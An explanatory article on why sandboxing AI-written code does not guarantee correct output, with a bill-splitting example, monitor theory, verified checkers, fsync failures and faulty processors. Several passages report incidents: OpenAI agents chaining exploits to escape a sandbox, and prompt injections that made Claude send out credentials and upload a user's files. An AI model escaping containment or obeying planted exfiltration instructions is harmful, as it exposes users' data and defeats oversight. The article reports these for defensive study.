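# Sandboxing and correctness: why a contained program can still lose data or give wrong answers, and how AI-written software is checked

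## What a sandbox guarantees and what correctness means

A sandbox restricts a program to the files, memory, network connections and other resources that a policy allows. People use one to run software they cannot vouch for. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives the Java applet as a familiar example. Applets were small programs that came with web pages and ran in the browser, usually without access to the user's files or network.

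In 2026, untrusted code often comes from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. AI coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write programs and run commands on a developer's own computer. Wang and Zheng (2026) observe in *Sandlock* that these agents routinely execute code that no human has reviewed. Software counts as AI-written if a language model produced all or most of it, even if a person read it afterwards.

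A specification is a statement, in words or in logic, of what a program should do. A program is functionally correct if its outputs and stored data are what its specification requires. A sandbox limits what the program can reach, but the program can still compute the wrong answer or store the wrong data with the resources it has.

### How a sandbox decides on a request

The standard picture of protection appears in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder. They imagined an impenetrable wall around each object that needs protection, with a door and a guard who checks whether the visitor has the authority to enter.

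Their simplest working example protects memory. An extra piece of hardware between the processor and the memory holds the lowest address the program may use and the number of locations beyond it that the program may use. The hardware checks every read and write against those two numbers. The program cannot change them because the instruction that loads them works only while a special bit is on. An ordinary program can turn that bit on only by handing control to the supervisor, the program in charge of the machine.

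Access to files and networks works the same way. An ordinary program can't operate a disk or network card directly. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, through a request called a system call. The kernel checks the request against the sandbox policy, the rules for which operations the program may perform on which resources. If the policy allows the operation, the kernel performs it and returns the result. Otherwise, it returns an error code and leaves the file or connection unchanged.

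OpenAI had to build this comparison by hand for Codex on Windows. Windows gives every running process a token, a record of whose permissions it has. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex launches commands under a special "write-restricted" token, which makes every write pass two checks. The account that runs the command must have permission to write there, and so must at least one identity on a short list attached to the token. OpenAI put an invented identity called sandbox-write on that list and gave it write access to the project folder and any other folders the user names. It also explicitly denied it write access to a few places inside the project, such as the folder where the version-control program Git keeps the project's history. If a command tries to overwrite a private letter elsewhere on the disk, the account may well pass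 the first check, but the second check fails and Windows refuses the write. Any process that the command starts inherits the same restrictions.

Sandlock, the Linux sandbox that Wang and Zheng built for agents, has the kernel enforce simple rules and sends requests that need more than a fixed rule to a supervisor, a separate trusted process. The supervisor can allow a request, deny it, or perform a substitute operation. For example, it may divert a program's file writes into a separate copy, which the user later merges or discards. A program might also submit a harmless network address for checking, then swap in another before the kernel uses it. To prevent this, the supervisor reads the address once, checks its own copy, and uses that copy to make the connection itself. Sandlock denies any request it cannot decide soundly.

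A sandbox protects little if a program can bypass its checks. Saltzer and Schroeder called the requirement that a system check every access to every object complete mediation. OpenAI's first Windows prototype met this requirement for file writes but not for network access. It set configuration variables that pointed network traffic at a dead address. Many common tools obey such variables, but nothing forced them to. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and notes that a process could open a connection directly. Many programs would have done so without any intent to evade the sandbox. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account and uses a firewall rule to block all outgoing traffic from that account. This setup needs administrator rights, which OpenAI had hoped to avoid asking for.

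### Where the boundary sits

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts sandboxes by where the boundary lies. In the lightest form, the contained program runs on the same kernel as everything else, and the kernel restricts that one process and its descendants. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap and Landlock on Linux work this way. Claude Code uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, its sandbox by default allows reading, allows writing inside the project folder and blocks network access. Process restrictions are quick to set up. Wang and Zheng tested their own product, Sandlock, on their own workstation and measured about 6 milliseconds to start a command, against about 300 for a Docker container, a heavier package with its own view of the file system. An agent may launch dozens of short commands a minute, so a gap that size would be noticeable.

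A virtual machine puts the boundary lower. It uses software and hardware to imitate a whole computer with its own kernel, so the contained program never makes a system call to the host computer's kernel. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, because it thought users could not be expected to judge shell commands. The virtual machine contains a folder that the user picks and a configuration folder, and programs inside it cannot see the rest of the user's disk. Of the 22 agent sandboxes that Prasakis lists, 12 rely on a separate kernel alone, though he was looking for that kind.

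With WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that browsers and servers can run, the program that executes the code enforces the sandbox. A WebAssembly module has no instruction for opening a file or a connection. It can do so only by calling functions that the surrounding program, the host, supplies. According to the project's documentation, an application cannot leave the sandbox except through those interfaces. Wasmtime, a program for running such modules, also keeps each running module's memory separate from that of the others. The policy is therefore largely the host's choice of functions, and it is very strict if the host supplies only a function for reading one particular file.

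These differences affect speed, convenience and how hard it is to escape the sandbox, but they matter much less for correctness, because all of these designs limit which resources a program can use without checking whether it uses them correctly.

### What a working sandbox protects

Suppose the sandbox works, so that every access passes through the mechanism and the program cannot alter, disable or bypass it. This is a generous assumption. Prasakis points to the OpenAI agents that chained together several vulnerabilities, escaped their sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In his informal survey, fewer than 40% of the people who use coding agents ran them in a sandbox at all. The assumption is still useful, because any problem that remains under it cannot be caused by a weak sandbox.

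The trusted base of a sandbox's guarantee is everything that must work for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not cover. For Sandlock, Wang and Zheng include the Linux kernel, the supervisor and the agent software that embeds the sandbox, and they treat attacks through kernel flaws as out of scope. Engineers try to keep the trusted base small, and they prefer old, heavily attacked components to new ones. Anthropic's experience supports this preference. The virtual-machine software and established Linux mechanisms it used held up, while a network filter it had written itself failed.

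A sandbox's protection does not depend on why a program misbehaves. Prasakis describes two boundaries. The first, between the sandbox and the user's computer, protects the files and programs outside the sandbox. The second, between the sandbox and the network, stops data inside the sandbox from leaking out and stops the contained program from attacking other machines. Protection is strongest for secrets kept outside the sandbox, because a password that never enters it cannot leak from it, whether the misbehavior is caused by a careless user, an attacker or the model itself.

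In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud-service credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Training had not prevented this, and Anthropic argues that little at the model level could have, because the instruction came from the legitimate user. A sandbox can stop the theft regardless of who gives the instruction, with a file boundary that hides the credentials or a network rule that blocks the transfer.

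The guarantee is only as good as the policy, though. Claude Cowork's network rules had to allow traffic to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's account on those servers. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was permitted. Anthropic concluded that the sandbox "worked perfectly", even though it had let the files out. The company has since tightened the filter to pass only requests that carry the virtual machine's own access token.

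Tightening a sandbox policy helps when the policy allows more than its purpose requires, but it helps less with damage to things the program needs for its job. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a guide for Claude Code users, warns that any sandbox with a writable project folder still leaves the code in that folder open to modification. The agent needs that access because the user wants it to modify the code. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) argue more generally in *AI Sandboxes* that isolation mechanisms can establish a claim about isolation, but other claims about the system need their own evidence.

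### A program that splits bills

An example illustrates the other claim. Three friends, Ana, Ben and Carla, share expenses, and a language model has written them a program that splits each bill and keeps a running balance for each member. A positive balance means the group owes the member money, and a negative one means the member owes the group. The program works in whole cents. Its sandbox lets it read and write only the file that holds the balances and gives it no network access. It is hard to think of a tighter policy that would still let the program work.

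The specification has three requirements:

1. The shares of a bill are whole numbers of cents that add up to the bill.
2. No two shares of the same bill differ by more than one cent.
3. After each bill, a member's new balance is the old balance, plus whatever the member paid towards the bill, minus the member's share.

Ana pays a restaurant bill of 10,000 cents, to be split equally with Ben and Carla. 10,000 is not divisible by three, so one of them has to cover an extra cent. If Ana does, her share is 3,334 cents and the others' shares are 3,333 each. Her balance rises by 10,000 − 3,334 = 6,666, and Ben's and Carla's each fall by 3,333.

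Those changes add up to zero because the payments towards a bill total the bill and, by the first requirement, so do the shares. A correctly recorded bill therefore never changes the sum of the balances. If the group starts from zero, the balances must add up to zero after every recorded bill. A condition that must hold at every point of a stated kind, here after each recorded bill, is called an invariant. It is weaker than the full specification but often much easier to check.

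A faulty version of the program divides 10,000 by 3, drops the remainder and charges everyone 3,333 cents, so the shares add up to 9,999. If the friends started from zero, Ana's balance is now 6,667 cents, but Ben and Carla together owe only 6,666, so nobody owes the last cent Ana is due. This breaks both the first requirement and the invariant.

A second faulty version splits the bill properly and goes wrong when it saves the result. Say that last month ended with Ana at +4,000 cents, Ben at −4,000 and Carla at zero. The program should add the new amounts to the old ones. Instead it writes the new amounts over them:

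| | Last month | Correct new balance | Balance the faulty version stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +4,000 | +10,666 | +6,666 |
| Ben | −4,000 | −7,333 | −3,333 |
| Carla | 0 | −3,333 | −3,333 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ben's old debt of 4,000 cents is gone. The stored balances still add up to zero, so a check of the invariant would pass. Only the third requirement, which ties the new balances to the old ones, rules this version out.

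Neither version breaks the sandbox policy. Both send the kernel requests to open, read and write to the data file, and the policy allows all of them. The correct program makes the same kinds of request. The division that loses the cent involves no request to the kernel, because it is arithmetic on numbers in the program's own memory. The write that erases Ben's debt goes through the kernel, which allows it because the policy permits writing to that file.

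## Why containment does not imply correctness

The version of the bill splitter that erased Ben's debt never broke its sandbox policy. That one case already proves that a contained program can be incorrect. It leaves open whether the problem is a quirk of the example that a stricter policy or a cleverer sandbox would remove. The general argument has three premises:

1. A sandbox policy restricts which operations a program may perform on which resources, without reference to what the program is for.
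2. Correctness is a relation between a program's inputs, stored data and outputs, and the program's specification defines that relation.
3. Any policy that permits useful writes and outputs also permits wrong values through the same operations.

A program can obey its sandbox policy completely and still store or output the wrong data. Stronger enforcement doesn't prevent these errors, because they involve no forbidden operation.

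The bill splitter's policy allows far more results than its specification does. If the program stores each of the three balances as a 64-bit number, the policy lets it write any of 2^192 possible sets of balances, about 6 followed by 57 zeros. After Ana pays the restaurant bill of 10,000 cents, the specification accepts exactly three of those sets, one for each person who might cover the odd cent.

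There are two trivial exceptions. First, a policy could allow only one value, for instance by letting a program write only "done" to a status file. If "done" is the right value, the program cannot write a wrong one, although it can still fail to write anything. Such a policy works only if its writer knows the answer in advance and the answer never changes. Second, a specification could accept everything the policy allows, as it might for a program that fills a disk with meaningless test data. People mostly want programs for other cases, where the right answer depends on inputs nobody has seen yet.

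### Each property without the other

Correctness doesn't imply containment either. In the table, a program counts as contained if everything it does stays within the sandbox policy.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | The program records the restaurant bill properly and touches only the balance file. | The program touches only the balance file and erases Ben's old debt. |
| Not contained | The program records the bill properly and also uploads Ana's photos to a stranger. | The program erases Ben's debt and uploads the photos. |

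The program that steals photos counts as correct because the specification covers only shares and balances. The friends could rule it out by adding a requirement that the program do nothing else. But that would copy the sandbox policy into the specification, and they would still need a sandbox or some other evidence to know that the program follows the policy.

Anyone deciding whether to rely on the program needs evidence about both properties. Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about a deployed system can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. If the claim is that the friends can safely settle their debts from the stored balances, excellent evidence of isolation doesn't make up for missing evidence about the arithmetic.

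### Whether policies ignore purpose

People choose sandbox policies for a purpose, as OpenAI did when it let Codex write to the project folder. But the operating system checks each request only against identities, folders and permissions, not against that purpose.

A more serious difficulty is that, under the definition in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), a security policy can refer to what a program is for. Schneider counts any condition on the set of executions a program can produce as a security policy, so "the stored balances are right" would qualify. He also argues for policies that depend on the application, such as a rule that a seller who has taken a customer's payment may do nothing except provide the service.

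The premise covers only policies about files, memory, connections and similar resources. Schneider calls the vocabulary of operating systems a coarse basis for deciding how much access a program needs, and says that policies written in it can often only approximate what people want.

Actual sandbox policies fit the narrower description well. Native Client was Google's system for running compiled programs inside the Chrome browser. In *RockSalt* (2012), Morrisett, Tan and colleagues state its policy in four clauses. The program reads and writes data only in specified segments of memory, executes code only from a separate segment, never executes certain instructions, such as system calls, and communicates with the browser only through a fixed set of entry points. The policy would be the same for a chess game and a tax calculator.

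WebAssembly is an even clearer case. It requires a program calling a function through a table to pass arguments of the right types, which helps the program behave sensibly. Johnson, Thien and colleagues, in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify", 2021), present VeriWasm, a tool that checks whether compiled WebAssembly stays inside its sandbox. VeriWasm does not check the argument types in these calls. A call with the wrong types may well produce nonsense, but they argue that it cannot take the program outside its memory, and checking the types would have made the analysis much harder.

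### Could a sandbox block wrong answers?

A monitor with access to the correct balances could block a program from saving any others. If sandboxes could do this in general, a program could be allowed to write useful values without also being allowed to write wrong ones. A classification from the theory of concurrent programs helps to show the limits of this approach.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models an execution as an infinite sequence of program states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its executions belong to the set.

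A safety property requires that something bad never happens. The word "safety" is technical here, and the bad thing need not be dangerous. Write σ for an execution, σᵢ for its first i states and β for any infinite continuation. P is a safety property if, for every σ,

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

Every violation happens by some identifiable point in the execution, and nothing later can repair it. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a rule that an account balance is never below zero. Once the balance goes negative, the execution has broken the rule for good.

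A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α can still turn out well:

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

One example is the property that a request eventually receives an answer. However long someone has waited, the answer might still come, so observing the program for a finite time can't prove that the property has failed.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a program that should compute a result and stop, correctness consists of partial correctness and termination. Partial correctness means that if the program finishes, its result is right. This is a safety property because finishing with a wrong result is a bad event that nothing can undo. Termination means that the program eventually finishes, which is a liveness property.

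Schneider later studied enforcement by monitors that watch a program's steps as they happen and stop the program when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls, operating-system kernels and most other protection mechanisms work this way. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the current execution, not on what the program might have done in other circumstances. It cannot allow a violation on the chance that a later step will repair it, because the program might stop first. It must also reject a bad execution within a finite number of steps. Schneider shows that any policy meeting these conditions is a safety property, so these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

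Schneider's argument limits what a monitor can enforce, but it does not rule out a monitor that stops every wrong set of balances, because partial correctness is a safety property. The claim that useful permissions always let wrong values through therefore holds only for policies that do not contain the specification.

#### What the monitor would need

A monitor for the bill splitter has to contain the rules for shares and balances. Checking only that the balances add up to zero would miss the loss of Ben's debt. A generic rule such as "a balance must never fall below zero" makes sense for many bank accounts, but in this program it would forbid every state in which anyone owes anything.

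The monitor also has to receive the bill directly from Ana, because writes to the balance file don't show what she paid. If the monitor gets the amount from the program, and the program has misread 10,000 as 1,000, the monitor will approve balances for the wrong bill. It also needs a trustworthy record of the old balances, since the rule for new ones depends on them. Three numbers are enough here, but Schneider describes a condition that needs ever more memory, namely that a variable always equal the sum of all its earlier values.

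Even with a good rule, someone has to connect the rule to the program's actual steps. Schneider discusses a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The policy works as intended only if its author has identified every way the program can read a file or send a message, and some of those ways may be deep inside the program. A monitor for balances has the same problem if the program can change them in more than one way.

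Finally, the check has to be practical. Checking a split bill takes a few additions and subtractions. For other programs, checking an answer may take as long as finding it, or nobody may have defined precisely what a good answer is. For tasks that do have a practical check, result checkers are monitors of this kind. They test a single output without trusting the program that produced it.

The monitor can still be useful, but the protection against wrong balances comes from a specification and a check that someone added. The limits on file and network access contribute only by stopping the program from tampering with the monitor or bypassing it.

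#### What happens after it blocks something

Suppose the monitor stops the faulty version from overwriting last month's balances. The file still records Ben's old debt, but it doesn't include the 10,000 cents Ana paid for dinner, so the friends still don't have the correct balances.

Schneider makes the same point with the example of a seller. After payment, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot guarantee the service, because the seller can comply by stopping altogether.

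Adding a deadline doesn't solve the problem. "The program updates the balances within ten seconds" is a safety property, because a violation is final once the ten seconds are up. But a monitor can't prevent that violation by stopping the program, because the time still runs out. Schneider uses a similar time limit to show that monitors can't enforce every safety property.

The monitor could instead replace a wrong step with a right one. Researchers later proved that monitors able to insert and suppress actions can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. But to insert the right balances, the monitor has to compute them, so someone has to write a correct bill splitter and put it in the monitor. This can be worthwhile if the trusted version is simple and the untrusted one is faster or more convenient, but for a program this small, the friends might as well run the trusted version.

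### Tighter permissions and snapshots

The usual advice for a program that does damage is least privilege, which means giving it only the access its task requires. That limits how much data a bug can ruin, but the bill splitter already uses only one file and can't work without it, so a bug could still ruin that file.

Suppose the friends tighten the policy anyway, so that the program can only add lines to the file, not change existing ones. The faulty version can no longer destroy last month's balances, but it still adds a line with the wrong balances, and anyone who reads the latest line gets the wrong answer. The friends are better off because they can look up the old figures, but they still have to notice that something is wrong.

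In Schneider's theory, a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, but it may forbid acceptable executions too. The strictest policy permits no executions at all. Under that policy the program never stores a wrong balance, but the friends can't use it.

Snapshots let the user reverse a program's mistakes, as does Sandlock's separate copy of a program's writes. This is valuable protection against sudden, obvious damage, and coding agents have already destroyed data through operations they had permission to perform. But the user, or some check, has to detect the damage and identify a snapshot taken before it.

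If the program erases Ben's debt in March and Ana notices in June, restoring the last good snapshot brings back the 4,000 cents but discards every bill since March. If the friends kept their receipts, they can enter the bills again, but the same program will repeat the mistake. A rollback also can't undo what people did because of the wrong balances. Ben may have paid Ana 3,333 cents, considered the matter closed and left for another city. A snapshot makes it easier to recover from an error because it preserves old information that a correct program could use later, but it doesn't make the program's next answer right.

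### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can inspect the code of any given program and always determine whether the program is correct, so a sandbox cannot perfectly screen out incorrect programs before running them.

A program can be treated as computing a partial function from inputs to outputs, with no value for inputs on which the program never finishes. If at least one program's function has a given property and at least one program's function lacks it, no algorithm can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether its function has that property.

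Being a correct bill splitter is a property of this type, and the proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes on a given input. No algorithm can answer that question correctly in every case. Suppose a perfect inspector for bill splitters existed. For any program p and input x, we can build a new program that runs p on x, discards the result and then splits bills correctly. If p finishes on x, the new program is a correct bill splitter. If p runs forever, the new program never gets to the bills, so it is incorrect. The inspector could therefore be used to decide whether any program finishes on any input, which is impossible, so a perfect inspector cannot exist.

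The same construction works for any property that the function with no values lacks. If that function has the property, the construction works for the opposite property.

The theorem rules out only a single algorithm that gives the right verdict on every program. It does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct, though people sometimes cite it as if it did, and a programmer can write a program in a way that makes the proof easier. The theorem also allows inspectors that sometimes answer "don't know" or reject some correct programs. It doesn't apply to checking a single output or to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a particular instruction. Nor does it apply when the possibilities are finite. If no bill exceeds a million cents and each run has a time limit, a computer can try the splitting step on every possible bill for three people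 and check the shares.

The theorem rules out perfect prediction of containment as well as correctness, so it does not explain why correctness is harder to guarantee either. If the correct bill splitting in the proof is replaced with an attempt to write outside the program's memory, the same reasoning shows that no algorithm can always predict whether a program will ever make such an attempt.

A sandbox doesn't need to predict exactly what a program will do. It can check each operation as it happens, or accept only programs in a restricted form that is easy to check, and block whatever fails the check or can't be checked. Blocking always preserves containment, because a program that does nothing stays within its bounds, but it doesn't give the user the correct answer they wanted. This difference seems to matter much more in practice than undecidability does.

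### One proof for every program

Because a checker can reject programs, a single proof can also cover an enormous number of them. RockSalt, a checker for Native Client programs, reads a compiled program before it runs and accepts or rejects it. The proof shows that any program RockSalt accepts, if started in a suitable environment, will read and write only its own data segments and execute only its own code.

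Most of the difficulty comes from the x86 processor, whose instructions vary in length. If a program jumps into the middle of an instruction, the processor reads the remaining bytes as different instructions, which might be forbidden ones. The checker therefore requires an instruction to begin at every 32nd byte. Before any jump to a computed address, the program must also include an instruction that forces the address onto one of those boundaries. The proof then shows that a program in a safe state always reaches another safe state within one or two instructions, so it never leaves the permitted area. The proof does not depend on what the program computes.

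Morrisett and colleagues wrote the core of the RockSalt checker in about 80 lines of Coq, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs about them. The definitions of the checker and the processor model take about 5,000 lines, and the proofs another 10,000. For actual use, they translated the checker by hand into fewer than 100 lines of C, and the proof does not cover that translation. They compared the C version's results with those of Google's checker on more than two thousand small generated programs, and the results always matched. RockSalt checks roughly a million instructions per second, so checking one more program takes almost no time.

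VeriWasm does a similar job for WebAssembly. The Lucet compiler translates WebAssembly into machine code and adds the checks that keep each program in its sandbox. A bug in one of Lucet's optimizations once allowed malicious code to read arbitrary memory. VeriWasm inspects the machine code after optimization, so it doesn't have to trust the compiler. It caught all 11 sandbox bugs in a test collection and accepted all 119 real programs and benchmarks that Johnson and colleagues tried. The tool is about 3,000 lines of Rust code, and the formal work on its analysis is about 1,800 lines of Coq, of which about 500 are proofs. The proofs don't cover the disassembler, which turns machine code back into readable instructions, or the runtime software that manages memory and system calls.

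Johnson and colleagues explain that their project was small because they checked only isolation and could ignore most of what the machine code computes. Proving the compiler correct, meaning that the machine code always does what the original program does, would have taken much more work. CompCert, a C compiler with such a proof, took 100,000 lines of Coq and six person-years for the proof alone. If a compiler bug turned an addition in the bill splitter into a subtraction, VeriWasm would still accept the machine code as long as the program stayed within its memory.

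Proving full functional correctness can take a lot of work, as the operating-system kernel seL4 shows. Its developers proved that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification requires, which includes never crashing. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. The proof was 200,000 lines long, written by hand and checked by computer. Design, documentation, implementation and verification took about 25 person-years, including a good deal of new research and tool-building. The group completed the proof in 2009 and has since extended it to binary code, security properties and more kinds of hardware, according to its *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*.

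| | RockSalt | VeriWasm | seL4 in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof is about | Isolation of every program the checker accepts | Isolation of every program the analysis accepts | Full behavior of one kernel |
| What the specification describes | Four rules about memory, instructions and entry points, plus a processor model | Limits on memory access and jumps, plus a model language with 19 instructions | What the kernel does in every situation |
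| Definitions other than proofs | About 5,000 lines, including the checker | About 1,300 lines, including the formal version of the analysis | No directly comparable count |
| Proof | About 10,000 lines | About 500 lines | About 200,000 lines |
| Program | About 80 lines of Coq | About 3,000 lines of Rust | 7,500 verified lines of C |

The comparison is rough because the projects used different tools and left different parts unverified, and the RockSalt and VeriWasm teams report their effort in lines rather than person-years. Proofs about sandboxes can be long relative to the code they cover. RockSalt has about 125 lines of proof for each line of its core checker, compared with about 27 for each verified line of C in seL4. The bill splitter would also need a far shorter proof than an operating-system kernel.

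RockSalt's proof covers any program its checker accepts, including programs not yet written and new versions rewritten by a language model, but a correctness proof for the bill splitter covers only that program. If the friends want a version that splits bills by income, they need a new specification and at least a partly new proof.

Programs can share some of this work. A proof about a common library or compiler benefits everyone who uses it, and language models may make proofs much easier to write. The 25 person-years of work on seL4 likewise benefit every program that runs on it, because the kernel can keep many programs apart. But someone still has to specify what each new program should do with the shared parts and show that it does so. Even a perfectly correct kernel would not stop the faulty bill splitter from erasing Ben's debt.

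## What storing data correctly requires

The bill splitter that erased Ben's debt saved the wrong balances, and the disk stored them exactly as written. Even when a program computes the right balances, the computer can lose or alter them on the way to the disk or afterwards.

Storing data correctly has four requirements:

1. An update that takes several writes happens wholly or not at all. Database engineers call this atomicity.
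2. Once a program has reported that it saved something, the data survive a crash or a power cut. This is durability.
3. Stored data stay unaltered until a program changes them on purpose.
4. The values saved are the ones the specification requires.

A sandbox helps keep stored data unaltered, because a program confined to another folder can't overwrite the friends' file. It does almost nothing to meet the other requirements.

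### A transfer interrupted by a crash

Suppose the bill splitter also keeps a coffee fund, in which Ana has 200 cents and Ben has 100. If Ana gives Ben 50 cents, the program has to store 150 for each of them. That takes two writes, because the two numbers are in different places on the disk. The total has to be 300 cents before and after the transfer.

Then the power fails. Operating systems and disks often reorder writes to save time, so either write may have reached the disk without the other:

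| Writes that reached the disk | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Only Ana's | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Only Ben's | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| Both | 150 | 150 | 300 |

If only Ana's write arrived, 50 cents are missing. If only Ben's arrived, he has gained 50 cents that Ana still has. Forcing the writes into a fixed order would rule out only one of these states.

Balances that add up to 300 can still be wrong. If the program confirmed the transfer to Ana before the crash, balances of 200 and 100 afterwards mean that the transfer was lost, which violates durability. If the program misread 50 as 5, it would store 195 and 105. Both writes would finish and the total would be right, but Ben would be 45 cents short.

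A crash during k unordered writes can leave the disk in any of 2^k states, because each write has either reached the disk or not. Twenty writes allow 1,048,576 states. *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* (Mohan, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) gives the same count for a single file-system operation that turns into many requests to the disk. The count assumes that each write is all or nothing, so a disk that can stop halfway through a write allows more states.

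#### How a write-ahead log repairs the damage

Many databases solve this problem with a write-ahead log, a separate file in which the program records a change before making it. For the coffee fund, it works like this:

1. The program adds a record to the log: "set Ana to 150 and Ben to 150". It attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the record's contents, so that it can later recognize a half-written record.
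2. The program waits until the record is on the disk. From then on the transfer counts as done, and the program can tell Ana so.
3. It writes the two balances, in any order.
4. It waits until both balances are on the disk, and then deletes the record.

After a crash, the program reads the log before doing anything else. If it finds a complete record, it overwrites the balances with 150 and 150, which corrects any of the four states in the table. If it finds no complete record, it leaves the balances alone, because the transfer either never changed them or had already finished. The record contains the final balances rather than an instruction to subtract 50, so the program can crash during the repair and start again without charging Ana twice.

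The log protects the balances only if the program observes both waits. If Ana's new balance reaches the disk before the log record does, a crash can leave balances of 150 and 100 with no record to repair them from. Deleting the record too early has the same effect. The log also doesn't check whether 150 is the right number. If the program had wrongly recorded 195 and 105, the log would restore those just as dependably.

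### When the wait goes wrong

On Linux and similar systems, an ordinary write only copies data into the page cache, an area of memory where the operating system keeps pieces of files. The system copies the data to the disk later. A program that needs to wait for the disk makes a system call named fsync, which is supposed to return only when the data are safely stored, or else to report an error.

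PostgreSQL, a widely used database, writes each transaction to a log and waits for fsync to succeed before telling the user that the transaction succeeded. From time to time, it copies the logged changes into its main files. It shortens the log only after fsync has succeeded for those files.

Around 2018, PostgreSQL's developers learned that this procedure could lose data. If fsync failed, PostgreSQL called it again. But Linux had already marked the failed pages as clean, as if the copy in memory matched the disk, so the second call had nothing to write and returned success. PostgreSQL then deleted the log entries, which were the only good copy left. *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?*, by Rebello, Patel and colleagues, says that PostgreSQL had been using fsync incorrectly for 20 years.

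To find out how common such problems were, Rebello and colleagues ran small programs on three Linux file systems, ext4, XFS and Btrfs, and made one disk write fail in each run. All three marked the failed pages as clean. Btrfs went back to the older contents, but ext4 and XFS kept the new contents in memory. On those two, a program that read its file back to check it would see the new data, but the old data would reappear once the system reused the memory or the computer restarted.

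They then tested five data-storage programs on a simulated file system that imitated these failures. None handled every case. Redis did not check the result of fsync before reporting success, and LMDB reported failures when the data on the disk were correct.

A post on the OpenLDAP developers' mailing list disputes the LMDB result, arguing that the test is invalid for a database that writes a single page synchronously and that the simulated failures may be unrealistic. The objection seems reasonable for the false alarms, but it doesn't apply to the PostgreSQL case, which began when a user's data were damaged after a real storage error.

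PostgreSQL now stops when fsync fails and rebuilds its files from the log when it restarts. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors*, the right response depends on the operating system. FreeBSD keeps the failed pages marked as unsaved, so a later call tries again. Recent versions of Linux report the error once and may still discard the data. On OpenZFS, a file system, fsync never reports failure and waits for as long as the fault lasts. But Despair Labs' *Why fsync() on OpenZFS can't fail (and what happens when it does)* (2024) describes rare cases in which the storage recovers and fsync reports success even though the data never reached the disk.

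The kernel can therefore enforce a sandbox policy perfectly and still drop a write that the policy allowed.

### Processors that miscompute

A program with no bugs can still store the wrong value if the processor miscalculates. Engineers call this silent data corruption when the program finishes normally and no error appears.

Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) traces missing files to a single faulty processor core. Meta compresses files that nobody is reading. Before decompressing a file, its software computes the file's size and skips the file if the size is zero. Some files were occasionally missing from the output. Engineers narrowed the problem from a cluster to one machine and then to one thread, and found that core 59 returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1^53 instead of 156. The same core correctly returned 142 for 1.1^52. The software skipped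 files because the core had wrongly computed their size as zero.

Such processors are not rare in large data centers. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Google engineers, reports a few bad cores per several thousand machines. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), also from Google, estimates that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, against an industry target of 100 to 500, and that about 1,000 per million silently corrupt data. Meta (2025) likewise reports about one fault per thousand devices.

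When Mitra and colleagues tested processors they already knew to be bad, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. This helps explain why these faults are so hard to identify. For one large group of servers, testing in the days before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines, and checks inside the applications found the last 10%. Google sent some suspect chips back to their makers, who could not reproduce any fault in 36% of them.

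This risk is remote for three friends with one laptop, and a bug in the bill splitter is much more likely. A company that keeps balances on tens of thousands of machines probably has some faulty processors.

Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days with one tool and every few days with a quicker one, but a faulty processor can still corrupt a balance between tests. Orthrus, a system built by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), checks programs' actual work. Programmers mark the operations that handle user data, and Orthrus validates them on other cores shortly afterwards. In tests with injected errors, it detected 87% of corruptions using one checking core and 96% using four. It slowed the applications by 2% to 6%. If a bill splitter's code subtracts the wrong number, though, Orthrus won't catch the mistake, because the checking core runs the same code and gets the same wrong answer.

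### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) discusses where in a system to put such checks. It uses the example of a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The program reads the file from A's disk and passes it to the network software, which splits it into packets. Software on B reassembles the packets and writes the file to B's disk.

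They list five things that could go wrong:

- A's disk returns incorrect data.
- The file system, the copying program or the network software makes a mistake while copying.
- A processor or its memory has a passing fault.
- The network loses, alters or repeats a packet.
- One of the computers crashes partway through.

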